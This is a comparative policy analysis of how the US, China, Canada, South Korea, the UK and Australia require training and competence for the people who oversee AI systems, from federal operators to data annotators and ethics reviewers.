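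A federal agency can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why a use does not meet the definition. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies did this for 110 uses and classed 445 as high-impact. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop it can be very hard to tell whether an AI system is the principal basis for a decision, and easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

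Under the definition, an AI use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But an agency that says its staff weigh the AI's output against other evidence has a good argument that the output is not the principal basis for a decision. If that argument succeeds, the duty to train those staff no longer applies, even though the agency relies on their judgement to limit the AI's influence.

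In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, issued a memo on AI in recruitment. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the agency considers that tools which support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool that ranks applicants as high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

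Pilot projects are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People who interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the minimum practices still apply "where practicable".

For other high-impact uses, the chief AI officer can waive a required practice, including training, by finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, and must recertify the waiver every year and publish a summary of it. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

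The minimum practices in M-25-21 do not apply to intelligence agencies, and none of the memorandum applies to AI that is part of a national security system. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit because an untrained official misread a score cannot base a legal claim on it alone, though they may have other claims.

### What agencies have reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. The public can follow agencies' progress mainly through their published inventories of AI uses.

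These inventories contain very little about operator training. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes one multiple-choice question about whether the agency has established "sufficient and periodic training" for operators. Agencies have to answer it only for fully deployed high-impact uses. The question doesn't cover the assessment that M-25-21 also requires, and the form has no field for how many operators the agency trained, how long the training lasted, or what the results were.

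*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's data in August 2026, lists 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported established training for 45 of them and training in progress for 82. They gave no answer for the other 318, or 71.5 percent. A blank does not prove that operators had no training, and many of these uses may not yet be deployed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) provides a fairer test because it looks only at deployed uses. It found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards, although that figure covers all safeguards, not just training.

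Some agencies filled the gaps around the deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies in April 2026 for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The VA had completed the nine risk management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four other uses back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Air Force Times reports that, for several of the VA's health care systems, the inventory lists staff training and oversight to reduce the risk of acting on inaccurate output. This links the training to a specific risk but does not show how well staff detect errors.

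The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which removed the duty to train their operators. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had posted no update. Quinn Anex-Ries of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. FedScoop describes only one waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It concerned independent review, so there is little sign that agencies are using waivers to avoid training.

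Homeland Security published its update in July. It filled in most of the missing fields, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that some information had disappeared. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had listed its licence plate tool as operational since September 2025. In the update, it moved the tool back to pilot status without explanation and deleted all its safeguard entries, which had read "in progress". Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers and erased safeguard entries it had already completed. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, complained that the public record shrinks as soon as the department decides a system is less risky.

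An officer who checks licence plate matches needs the same skill whether the inventory lists the system as a pilot or a deployment, but the inventory no longer shows whether anyone is preparing officers for the work.

### A course that nobody has to pass

Congress's legislation on AI training for federal staff mainly covers those who buy and manage technology. The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), usually called the AI Training Act, requires OMB to provide an AI training programme at least once a year. The programme covers employees responsible for programme management, research and testing, procurement, logistics or cost estimating. It includes people who oversee AI only if they do one of these jobs or the head of their agency adds them.

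The Act requires the programme to explain how AI works, how it can benefit the government, and what risks it poses, including discrimination and loss of privacy. The programme must also cover future trends and ways to reduce those risks. OMB has to update it at least every two years.

The Act requires OMB to offer the training, but it does not require employees to attend or pass a test. OMB must measure participation and collect feedback, neither of which shows what people learned. The Act excludes the Department of Defense and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and it expires in October 2032.

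Better-informed buyers can still help overseers. A procurement officer who knows that a summary tool may omit documents can insist that it list every document it read, which would give a referee a chance to notice any that are missing. But the Act's syllabus covers AI in general and does not prepare anyone to supervise a particular system.

### Operators and commanders of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Department of Defense's policy for the weapons that M-25-21 leaves out. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

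Under the 2023 text, the military services must establish training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to interfere. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and the procedures for using it. Controls must be readily understandable to a trained operator, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

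The directive is stricter than M-25-21 because someone has to certify the training and because the requirement also covers commanders, who decide where and when to use the weapon but may never operate it. The civilian rules mostly don't cover the equivalent managers. However, the directive doesn't define "appropriate" or set a common test, so certification shows that an operator went through the training but is weaker evidence of how that operator would judge an unexpected target.

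The department's training for ordinary uses of AI is at an earlier stage. In December 2026 the Pentagon was still developing required AI training that the director of its security training academy called "very basic" (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). In PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*, a speaker on the Army's AI strategy, identified as Saling, said the Army had worked out how to spread AI quickly but not "how to rapidly train people how to use it responsibly". The public can't easily check progress, because the department does not have to list its individual AI uses in an inventory.

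### The voluntary NIST framework

The main federal text for private companies, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, published it in January 2023. The framework lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for, and two of them concern the people who work with AI.

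The first, GOVERN 2.2, is that staff and partners receive training in AI risk management so they can carry out their duties in line with the organisation's policies. This is close to what the EU asks for in Article 4, though GOVERN 2.2 ties the training to each person's job.

MAP 3.4 is more demanding. It calls for processes to define, assess and document operators' and practitioners' proficiency with the system's performance and trustworthiness, and it mentions relevant technical standards and certifications. An organisation that took this seriously would have to decide what a competent overseer can do and then check whether its own overseers can do it. Testing the Nevada referees on old appeals with planted errors would do both. NIST does not prescribe such a test, and an organisation could instead define proficiency as finishing an online course.

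The NIST framework is voluntary, so nobody inspects a company for compliance with it alone. A state can give it legal force by referring to it in legislation, as Colorado did in its 2024 law on high-risk AI. As passed, that law required companies that use such AI to have a reasonable risk management programme, and named the framework as one of the standards for judging what is reasonable.

### Three approaches in the states

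Texas House Bill 3512, which took effect in September 2025, requires state agencies and local governments to have certain employees and officials complete AI training every year. For employees, the main criterion is using a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. The state's Department of Information Resources certifies the courses, which must cover how AI may be used in the employee's work and good practice in AI literacy.

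The Texas criterion is easy to apply but has little to do with oversight. A clerk who works at a computer must take the course even if they never use AI, while an inspector who works mostly on site and checks a few AI alerts may not have to, even if a missed alert could lead to an injury. The course also covers AI in general and does not require people to show that they can catch a particular system's errors.

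California addresses competence indirectly, through its privacy regulations on automated decisions. These apply to larger for-profit businesses that use personal data to make significant decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending, housing, education and health care. A business that already uses automated decision-making technology for these decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. Its duties include telling people about the technology in advance and, with exceptions, letting them opt out.

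The regulations cover a system only if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A person's involvement prevents this if the person meets three conditions:

- they know how to interpret and use the system's output
- they review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- they have the authority to make or change the decision.

This test resembles the one that European data protection authorities apply under the GDPR. It requires knowledge, authority and actual review, so a trained employee who approves every result unread would not count. Businesses don't have to meet these conditions, but those that do are exempt from the duties on automated decisions. The exemption gives companies a reason to prepare their reviewers well, but also to exaggerate how competent they are. The regulations require no particular course or examination, so the first dispute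 over a reviewer's knowledge may depend on training records and the reviewer's own account of how the system works.

Colorado's 2024 law took a third approach. As passed, it gave people a chance to appeal an adverse decision and required human review where technically feasible, but it did not specify what the reviewer had to know. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

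California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. It does not set professional qualifications for those evaluators or for the developers' own safety staff. A developer could appoint newcomers to either job, provided that it describes its procedures truthfully and follows them.

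### Where the rules stand, and whom they miss

The table places the main American rules on the scale that runs from encouragement to a licence with recurrent checks.

| Rule | Who receives the preparation | Form of the requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Operators of federal high-impact AI | Between a duty of effort and a prescribed course: the agency must train, but chooses the content and interval | Assessment required, but no pass mark |
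| AI Training Act | Federal staff who buy and manage technology, and others whom agencies designate | Encouragement for employees; OMB must provide the course | None |
| NIST framework | Staff of any organisation that adopts it | Encouragement | The organisation chooses how to assess proficiency |
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders of autonomous weapons | Prescribed training, with certification for operators | No common test |
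| Texas HB 3512 | Public employees who work at computers, and officials | Prescribed course, every year | No test of oversight skill |
| California privacy regulations | Reviewers of significant automated decisions at larger businesses | Similar to a duty to assign competent people, but the business can opt for other duties instead | None |

None of these rules requires an overseer to reach a set detection rate. The two with the firmest training requirements, for Texas public employees and for weapons operators, apply to government staff, and the rules largely leave out private overseers. If a company in a state without its own rules buys the recruitment tool that misreads two-column CVs, American discrimination law applies to the outcome, but no rule in the table requires the company to train its recruiter. An applicant the tool misranks has no right to a reviewer who knows about the fault.

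These rules can also leave out public employees. M-25-21 does not apply to the Nevada referee, who works for a state, and California's privacy regulations would not cover a government agency even in California. A referee in Texas would have to take the yearly course, but it would not help them spot a missing document unless the agency chose to teach that too.

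## What Chinese rules require

China regulates AI largely through separate rules for different uses, which ministries and agencies issue under broader laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, traces these rules from a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms to a 2026 rule on AI companions. In the rules on generative AI, companions and ethics review, the most detailed requirements concern people who label the data AI systems learn from. The requirements for staff who monitor a running service are much vaguer, and these rules barely cover people who use AI to make decisions about others.

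### People who label training data

Data annotation means adding information, such as categories or scores, to examples so that a model can learn from them. For generative AI, annotators also write sample answers and rank different answers to the same question.

The binding rule on training annotators is Article 8 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures for generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). It requires providers to give annotators "necessary training", make them more aware of the law and supervise their work. Providers must also write clear labelling rules and check samples for accuracy. The article sets no course length or test, so it only obliges providers to make an effort to train annotators.

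A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 fills in the details. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets out a full sequence:

- **Course.** Annotators learn the labelling rules, the software, how to check labels for quality and safety, how to protect the data, and how to recognise typical risks from past cases.
- **Test.** They then take a test on the relevant law, the labelling rules, the software, data security and the ability to judge safety risks.
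- **Permission.** Only those who pass may start work.
- **Renewal.** The organiser repeats the training and the test at intervals, and whenever the labelling rules change substantially. Anyone who fails loses permission to work, at least temporarily.

This is close to a licence with recurrent checks, except that the employer or its client issues it. It also addresses a problem that the American memorandum M-25-21 leaves open, by requiring new training after a major change in the rules. But the standard sets no pass mark, number of training hours or interval between tests. Assessors look at the syllabus, the test content and the records of everyone currently at work, but do not have to retest anyone. An organisation with an easy test could therefore comply.

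In the standard, "annotator" includes reviewers who check other people's labels, arbitrators who settle disagreements and supervisors who inspect the whole process, so all of them need to pass. Nobody may both label and review within the same task.

Annotators work on training data rather than on a system in use, so they are not overseers in the usual sense, but the two jobs require overlapping skills. In one of the standard's examples, a user asks how to download pirated software. One answer declines and suggests legal alternatives, and the other lists download addresses. The annotator has to mark the refusal as good and the list as bad. An overseer of a chatbot makes the same kind of judgement, but while a user waits and often without a second reviewer.

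The standard also requires organisers to discard a batch if more than 5 percent of its safety-related examples fail the safety check. This limit applies to the data rather than to each annotator, so a careless annotator in a good team could go unnoticed. Organisers must record who made each faulty label, who corrected it and what changed. They could use these records to calculate each annotator's error rate, which would be a better measure of competence than the entry test, but the standard does not require this.

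Annotators also learn to catch different problems from those an overseer in a hospital or benefits office needs to catch. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of an earlier draft of the annotation standard published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes a note that "safety" in the draft covered physical safety and disinformation, but also the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule. Passing the test shows some ability to recognise forbidden content, but it is weak evidence that an annotator would notice a plausible but wrong drug dose.

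### Staff who monitor a running service

A second national standard, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. These providers must train and test annotators much as the annotation standard requires. They must also employ "monitoring personnel" and use their findings to improve the quality and safety of the system's output.

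Monitoring personnel are closer to overseers than annotators are. The clause on them requires their number to suit the scale of the service, but it sets no course or test. A note adds that their duties include keeping up with national policy and analysing complaints from third parties. Much of this is office work done after the fact. The clause does not require anyone to watch conversations as they happen, and it does not give monitors the power to stop one.

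At least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of the 31 risks on the standard's list, which include incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A service can therefore pass even if one in ten sampled outputs contains a listed risk. The share should be lower in ordinary use, because the test questions deliberately cover known risks, but monitors of a popular service could still have many risky outputs to catch.

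The same standard shows that Chinese regulators can check a person's knowledge directly. Providers must put someone in charge of intellectual property in training data. Assessors interview that person, and the provider complies only if the interview fully demonstrates that the person understands the subject. An interview is a modest test, but it is harder to pass than a check of attendance lists. In a similar interview, assessors could ask a monitor to pick out the unsafe answers in a sample.

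The older rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media apply to a wider range of systems. The recommendation rules cover algorithms that rank search results, choose videos, or schedule and make decisions, and the synthetic media rules cover tools that generate text, voices, images or virtual people. The main duties 解 and colleagues identify concern the product and its users. For example, a service able to influence public opinion must register its algorithm with the authorities. A recommendation service must let users switch off personalisation and must not use their habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

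### The human takeover that disappeared from the companion rules

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on AI companions for public comment, which would have created a new overseer's job (*国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025). Article 11 would have required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm. The provider would also have had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

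The person taking over would have been an overseer in the strict sense, but the draft did not require any training for the role. A company could have met the takeover duty with a content moderator who knew its list of banned topics but had no idea how to talk to a suicidal person. The company would have had to report on takeovers in its safety assessment, so a regulator might have noticed the problem, but only afterwards.

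The final measures replace the takeover requirement with other duties in Article 13, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by a Japanese law firm. When a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. When a user's life or health is clearly in danger, or the user faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene with necessary measures, such as offering help, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

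The new wording covers more situations than the draft, whose takeover rule applied only to extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. But it does not explicitly require a person to intervene. A provider could argue that an automatic message with a crisis line's number, followed by an automatic alert to a parent, is enough. That may be better than relying on an untrained moderator. If the response is fully automatic, the question of what a moderator should know no longer arises.

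The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. These include AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The measures cover customer service bots, work assistants and study tools only if these involve such interaction.

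Besides technology, Article 9 requires providers to have content-management staff suited to the type and size of the service and the characteristics of its users. The article does not mention training, but a regulator could use the word "suited" to challenge a provider's staffing. For example, a team that has only ever filtered advertising is arguably unsuitable for a service whose users are mostly lonely people in their eighties. The regulator could raise this when a provider files its safety assessment, which is required when it launches a service and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider identifies users in extreme distress and how it intervenes.

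### Ethics committees

China also has rules for people who review AI projects before and during development. The rules, dated 20 March 2026, cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, health or public order. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that the industry ministry issued them jointly with nine other agencies. The full text appears in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin on discipline and research integrity.

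Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do such work must set up an ethics committee. Its members must include experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend a full review meeting, and these fields must all be represented. Two members are enough for a simplified review of a low-risk project or a small change. In an emergency the committee generally has 72 hours to complete its review, so members need the relevant expertise beforehand because they will have little time to learn about an unfamiliar system.

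The 2026 measures copy the committee's duties from general rules on research ethics that China adopted in 2023. AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, an English version of those rules, includes among these duties organising ethics review training for committee members and ethics training for scientific and technical staff. AI ethics reviewers are therefore supposed to receive training, though the provision doesn't mention its length or a test.

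An organisation whose committee is not able to carry out a review must use an outside service centre. These centres must employ full-time staff who are able to carry out AI ethics reviews. This requirement does not define competence, and neither does Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act. A centre may not carry out both the first review and the later expert check of the same project.

China Electronics News lists three kinds of project that need a second check by outside experts: systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise or steer public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. The experts report within 30 days, and the committee must then follow up at least every six months or so.

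Committee members resemble auditors more than overseers, because they judge a plan and do not see individual outputs. They can still make an overseer's job possible, because Article 15 requires them to check whether users will be able to control, guide and intervene in the system's basic operation. Article 14 of the EU Act requires something similar of providers. Committees must also check whether the project's scientific and technical staff have the required qualifications, but the list does not include the competence of the users who will have to intervene. A committee could therefore approve a hospital system with an excellent override function without asking whether the nurses using it will know when to override it.

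### Which requirements bind, and who checks

The strictest requirements are in the two generative AI standards, which have the weakest legal force because they are only recommended. Their numbers start with "GB/T", the prefix for recommended Chinese standards, according to a guide by the company Tech Jacks Solutions.

| Text | People covered | What it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Annotators | "Necessary training" | Binding |
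| Annotation standard, GB/T 45674 (2025) | Annotators, including their reviewers and supervisors | Set course, test, permission to work, retesting | Recommended |
| Service standard, GB/T 45654 (2025) | Annotators | Set course, test, permission to work, retesting | Recommended |
| Service standard, GB/T 45654 (2025) | Monitoring personnel | Enough people for the scale of the service | Recommended |
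| Companion measures (2026) | Content-management staff | People suited to the service and its users | Binding |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Committee members | Mixed expertise; training that the committee organises | Binding, on a trial basis |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Service-centre staff | Ability to carry out reviews | Binding, on a trial basis |

Companies may face more pressure to follow the service standard than its "recommended" status suggests. The 2023 measures require services that can influence public opinion to pass a safety assessment and register their algorithms. According to its introduction, the standard supports this registration, along with testing and evaluation. A company that wants a smooth registration therefore has good reason to test its annotators.

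Policy plans are weaker still. In December 2024 the National Data Administration issued opinions on developing the annotation industry. *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), a report from the Chinese research academy CAICT, treats them as an important step for the sector. The opinions guide officials and investment, but an annotator could not use them to demand a training course. Under Article 8 of the ethics measures, the state similarly "supports" ethics education and the creation of professional career paths but does not oblige anyone to take part.

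The penalties for breaking the binding rules are mostly mild. Under the 2023 measures, if no other law sets a penalty, authorities can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. In City-Yuwa's translation, the companion measures add fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in such cases, and up to 200,000 yuan (roughly €25,000) where a breach has harmed someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, but suspension could cost it far more.

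There is little evidence yet that authorities enforce the staffing and training duties in particular. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the service standard's stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. Ethics review is at an even earlier stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected provinces to explore how it could work in practice, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The companion measures, which had been in force for less than five months by December 2026, provide for a yearly check in which provincial authorities review safety assessments on paper and can inspect a provider on site.

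### People who decide with AI

The texts only partly support the conclusion that China regulates the people who label data and review content but not those who make decisions with AI. Annotators face detailed requirements, including a test, but the details come from recommended standards. The rules for staff who monitor content for generative AI and companion services cover their numbers and suitability but don't require a course or test. Ethics reviewers, who fit neither group, face firmer rules on expertise than the monitors do.

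China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt companies and institutions that develop or use it without offering it to the public. If a Chinese manufacturer built its own tool to rank job applicants and only its recruiters used it, the measures' training duty would not apply, even to the people who labelled the tool's training data. If the project raised ethical risks, a committee would still have to review it and ask whether recruiters could intervene.

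If the manufacturer voluntarily followed the annotation standard, it would test the person who labelled old CVs as strong or weak, record the result, and retest them when the labelling rules changed. Neither the standard nor the ethics measures would require it to test the recruiter who uses the ranking to reject applicants.

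## What Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and international standards require

Canada's federal government links officials' training to the harm an automated decision could do. South Korea and the United Kingdom have general rules on human supervision or involvement, and Australia requires basic AI training for all its federal staff. The main international standard for managing AI leaves it to each organisation to define competence.

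### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It comes from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages government administration, and covers decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) include granting benefits, admitting people to Canada and approving drugs for sale.

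Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to technology that "either assists or replaces" an official's judgement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also includes systems that only support a decision. A Canadian department therefore can't avoid its training duties by arguing that the AI is not the principal basis for a decision, as some American agencies have tried to do.

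Each department scores its own system with a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk worth up to 169 points, and the percentage score places the system in one of four levels. The level determines how much training staff need.

The scale changed recently. The 2023 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had a different training requirement at each level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a new scale, and the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table compares the 2023 edition with the draft that preceded the current edition. The current edition numbers some sections differently from the draft,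 so its wording on training may differ too.

| Level | Score | Training in the 2023 edition | Training in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | High-level training for each role on using the system and explaining its functions |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | Documentation on the system's design and functions | Same as Level I |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | Documentation and completed courses | Training for each role that includes the system's technical aspects, repeated over time |
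| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | Same as Level III |

The draft covers more people than the 2023 edition. Staff at the two lowest levels would get some training, where before they got nothing or only documents to read. The draft also covers every employee who develops, uses or manages a system or makes decisions relating to it. That includes managers, whom the American rules for civilian agencies mostly leave out. Recurring training would start at Level III instead of Level IV.

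But the draft drops the requirement to verify that people at Level IV have completed their training. That requirement covered only attendance rather than skill, but the training row doesn't replace it. Neither version includes a test, a pass mark or a minimum number of hours. The draft also doesn't specify how often "recurring" training is required.

The draft's training requirements increase most between Level II and Level III because the official's job changes there. At the two lower levels, the system may decide cases on its own, while people take part in quality assurance and can override it. At the two higher levels, a person must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and make the final decision in every case.

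This is a sensible place to raise the requirement, but it may underestimate the work at Level II, because the scale measures how much harm a decision could do, not how hard the system's errors are to spot. An official who does quality assurance at that level is an overseer in the strict sense, and may have to notice that a system is making the same small mistake in thousands of files, which can be harder than judging one file well.

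### A benefits tool that moves up a level

Suppose a Canadian department uses a tool to check employment insurance claims. At first, the tool only looks for missing documents and sorts claims into queues for officers. The department scores it 70 out of 169, or 41 percent, which puts it at Level II. Under the draft scale, officers learn in general terms how to use the tool and explain what it does.

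A year later, the department wants the tool to read claimants' letters and recommend whether to pay. This would change several answers in the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions on whether a system makes assessments that require judgement, whether it analyses unstructured data such as text, and how strongly a decision could affect someone's economic interests. If the new answers add 25 points, the score rises to 95, or 56 percent, and the department's tool moves to Level III.

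The level changes only if the department carries out a new assessment. The directive requires departments to review the assessment when a system's functions or scope change. Once the tool is at Level III, an officer must make the final decision on every claim, and the department's most senior official must approve the system. Officers also need recurring training that includes the technical side.

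That training could help officers catch the tool's errors. For example, the tool might sometimes mistake an employer's accusation, quoted in a claimant's letter, for the claimant's own admission. An officer who knows how the tool handles text would have a reason to check the letter before refusing the claim. But the draft gives "machine learning or governance of AI" as examples of technical content, so a department could teach a general lesson on machine learning without covering this fault.

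The department may also be able to keep the tool at Level II. The questionnaire has another 41 questions about how the department manages risk, worth up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 80 percent of these points (62 or more), it can deduct 15 percent from its risk score. In the example, the score would fall from 95 to about 81, or 48 percent. With this deduction, any risk score from 87 to 99 would drop from Level III to Level II.

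The areas listed for these extra points are consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, but not staff training. A department could therefore earn the deduction through good privacy safeguards and careful consultation. Its officers would then need less training, although the letters would be just as easy to misread. On the draft scale, the tool could even decide claims without an officer.

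Gaps in a department's knowledge can have a similar effect. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that bought its tool from a secretive supplier may therefore receive a lower level than one that knows its system's weaknesses.

### What Canadian departments must record and publish

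Departments must publish their impact assessments, so outsiders can challenge a score that looks too low. At Level II and above, outside experts must review the system before it goes into use. The 2024 draft requires at least one expert at Levels II and III and two at Level IV. These experts review the system and its paperwork, not the officials who will work with it.

The draft would provide more direct evidence on oversight by requiring departments to document complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which a person overrides the system, and to use the findings to correct problems. These records could reveal an officer who never overrides the system, or one whose overrides are usually reversed on appeal. They would be less useful for estimating what share of the system's errors officers catch, because an error that an officer misses produces no override. The department would learn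 of that error only if someone complained or if it rechecked a sample of approved cases.

Systems that departments developed or bought before the June 2025 amendment had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a consultancy's newsletter. The directive does not bind provinces, cities or private companies, so a private insurer could use the same claims tool without following these training rules.

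### South Korea: a duty to supervise

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to private companies. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes separate duties for transparency, for the safety of the most powerful models and for high-impact AI. High-impact AI resembles the EU's high-risk category and includes tools that evaluate school pupils.

Article 34 contains the main duties for high-impact AI. One is human oversight, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) summarises as a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. Companies must also draw up a plan to protect users, document what they have done to make the system safe and trustworthy, and be able to meaningfully explain the AI's results and the main criteria behind them.

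The duty to supervise in South Korea's Act is close to what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires of providers, but the Korean Act has no counterpart to the EU rule that overseers need "the necessary competence, training and authority". The enforcement decree requires companies to publish the name and contact details of the person who manages and supervises a high-impact system. This makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but companies do not have to publish what that person knows about the system or how well they catch its errors.

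Guidance may provide more detail. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that the National Information Society Agency, a public body, published practical guidelines on high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect. Such guidelines can include advice for companies to train their supervisors, and a regulator may take them into account, but they do not create a licence or an examination.

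The duty may also miss the people who most need training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) describes Article 34 as applying to businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it. If a school buys a tool to grade essays, the supplier must make supervision possible, but the teacher who checks the grades works for the school, which is the supplier's customer. That teacher is best placed to notice if the tool marks down pupils who write in short sentences. On this reading, Article 34 does not oblige the school to teach its staff what to look for.

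### The United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

British law addresses reviewers mainly through data protection. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person affected about it and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

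The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, has explained in draft guidance what counts as meaningful involvement. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the reviewer must have real power over the decision, understand what the system's output is based on, and be able to question or reverse it. Much like the test EU authorities apply under the GDPR, this requires both some knowledge and the power to act on it.

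The ICO's older guidance on AI and data protection covers training in more detail. It advises organisations to teach reviewers how the system works, what its limits are, when it is likely to mislead them, and how often it could be wrong. Reviewers should also learn how their own expertise should complement the system, and be able to explain why they accepted or rejected its output. This is advice on how to meet a legal test, and reviewers do not need a certificate or a minimum score to count as meaningfully involved.

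The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The recruiter who opens only the top 20 of 400 applications is one example, since nobody considers the other 380.

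In Britain, that employer now has more freedom than in the EU. Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* explains that the 2025 Act permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances, except where they involve special category data, such as health or ethnicity. The employer can let the tool reject the 380 applicants and give a human review to those who ask for one.

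This weakens one reason to train reviewers. Under the EU's stricter rule, whether a decision is lawful can depend on having a competent reviewer. A British employer can remove the reviewer and provide the safeguards instead. It still needs someone who can handle challenges, but only from applicants who suspect a mistake and complain. If the tool misread an engineer's two-column CV, the engineer would probably assume that someone else was better qualified.

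### Australia's course for all federal staff

Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government applies to federal agencies. The first version, from 2024, strongly recommended basic AI training for all staff. The second version took effect in December 2025 and made training in responsible AI use mandatory.

Like the Texas rule, the Australian one is broad and fairly easy to check. It also sets the same requirement for staff who draft emails with a chatbot and staff who review AI output on visa applications. Agencies can give the reviewers further training, and the earlier version of the policy encouraged extra preparation for certain roles. The general course can teach reviewers to be cautious about AI, but an agency would have to design its own exercises to show them which errors a particular visa tool makes.

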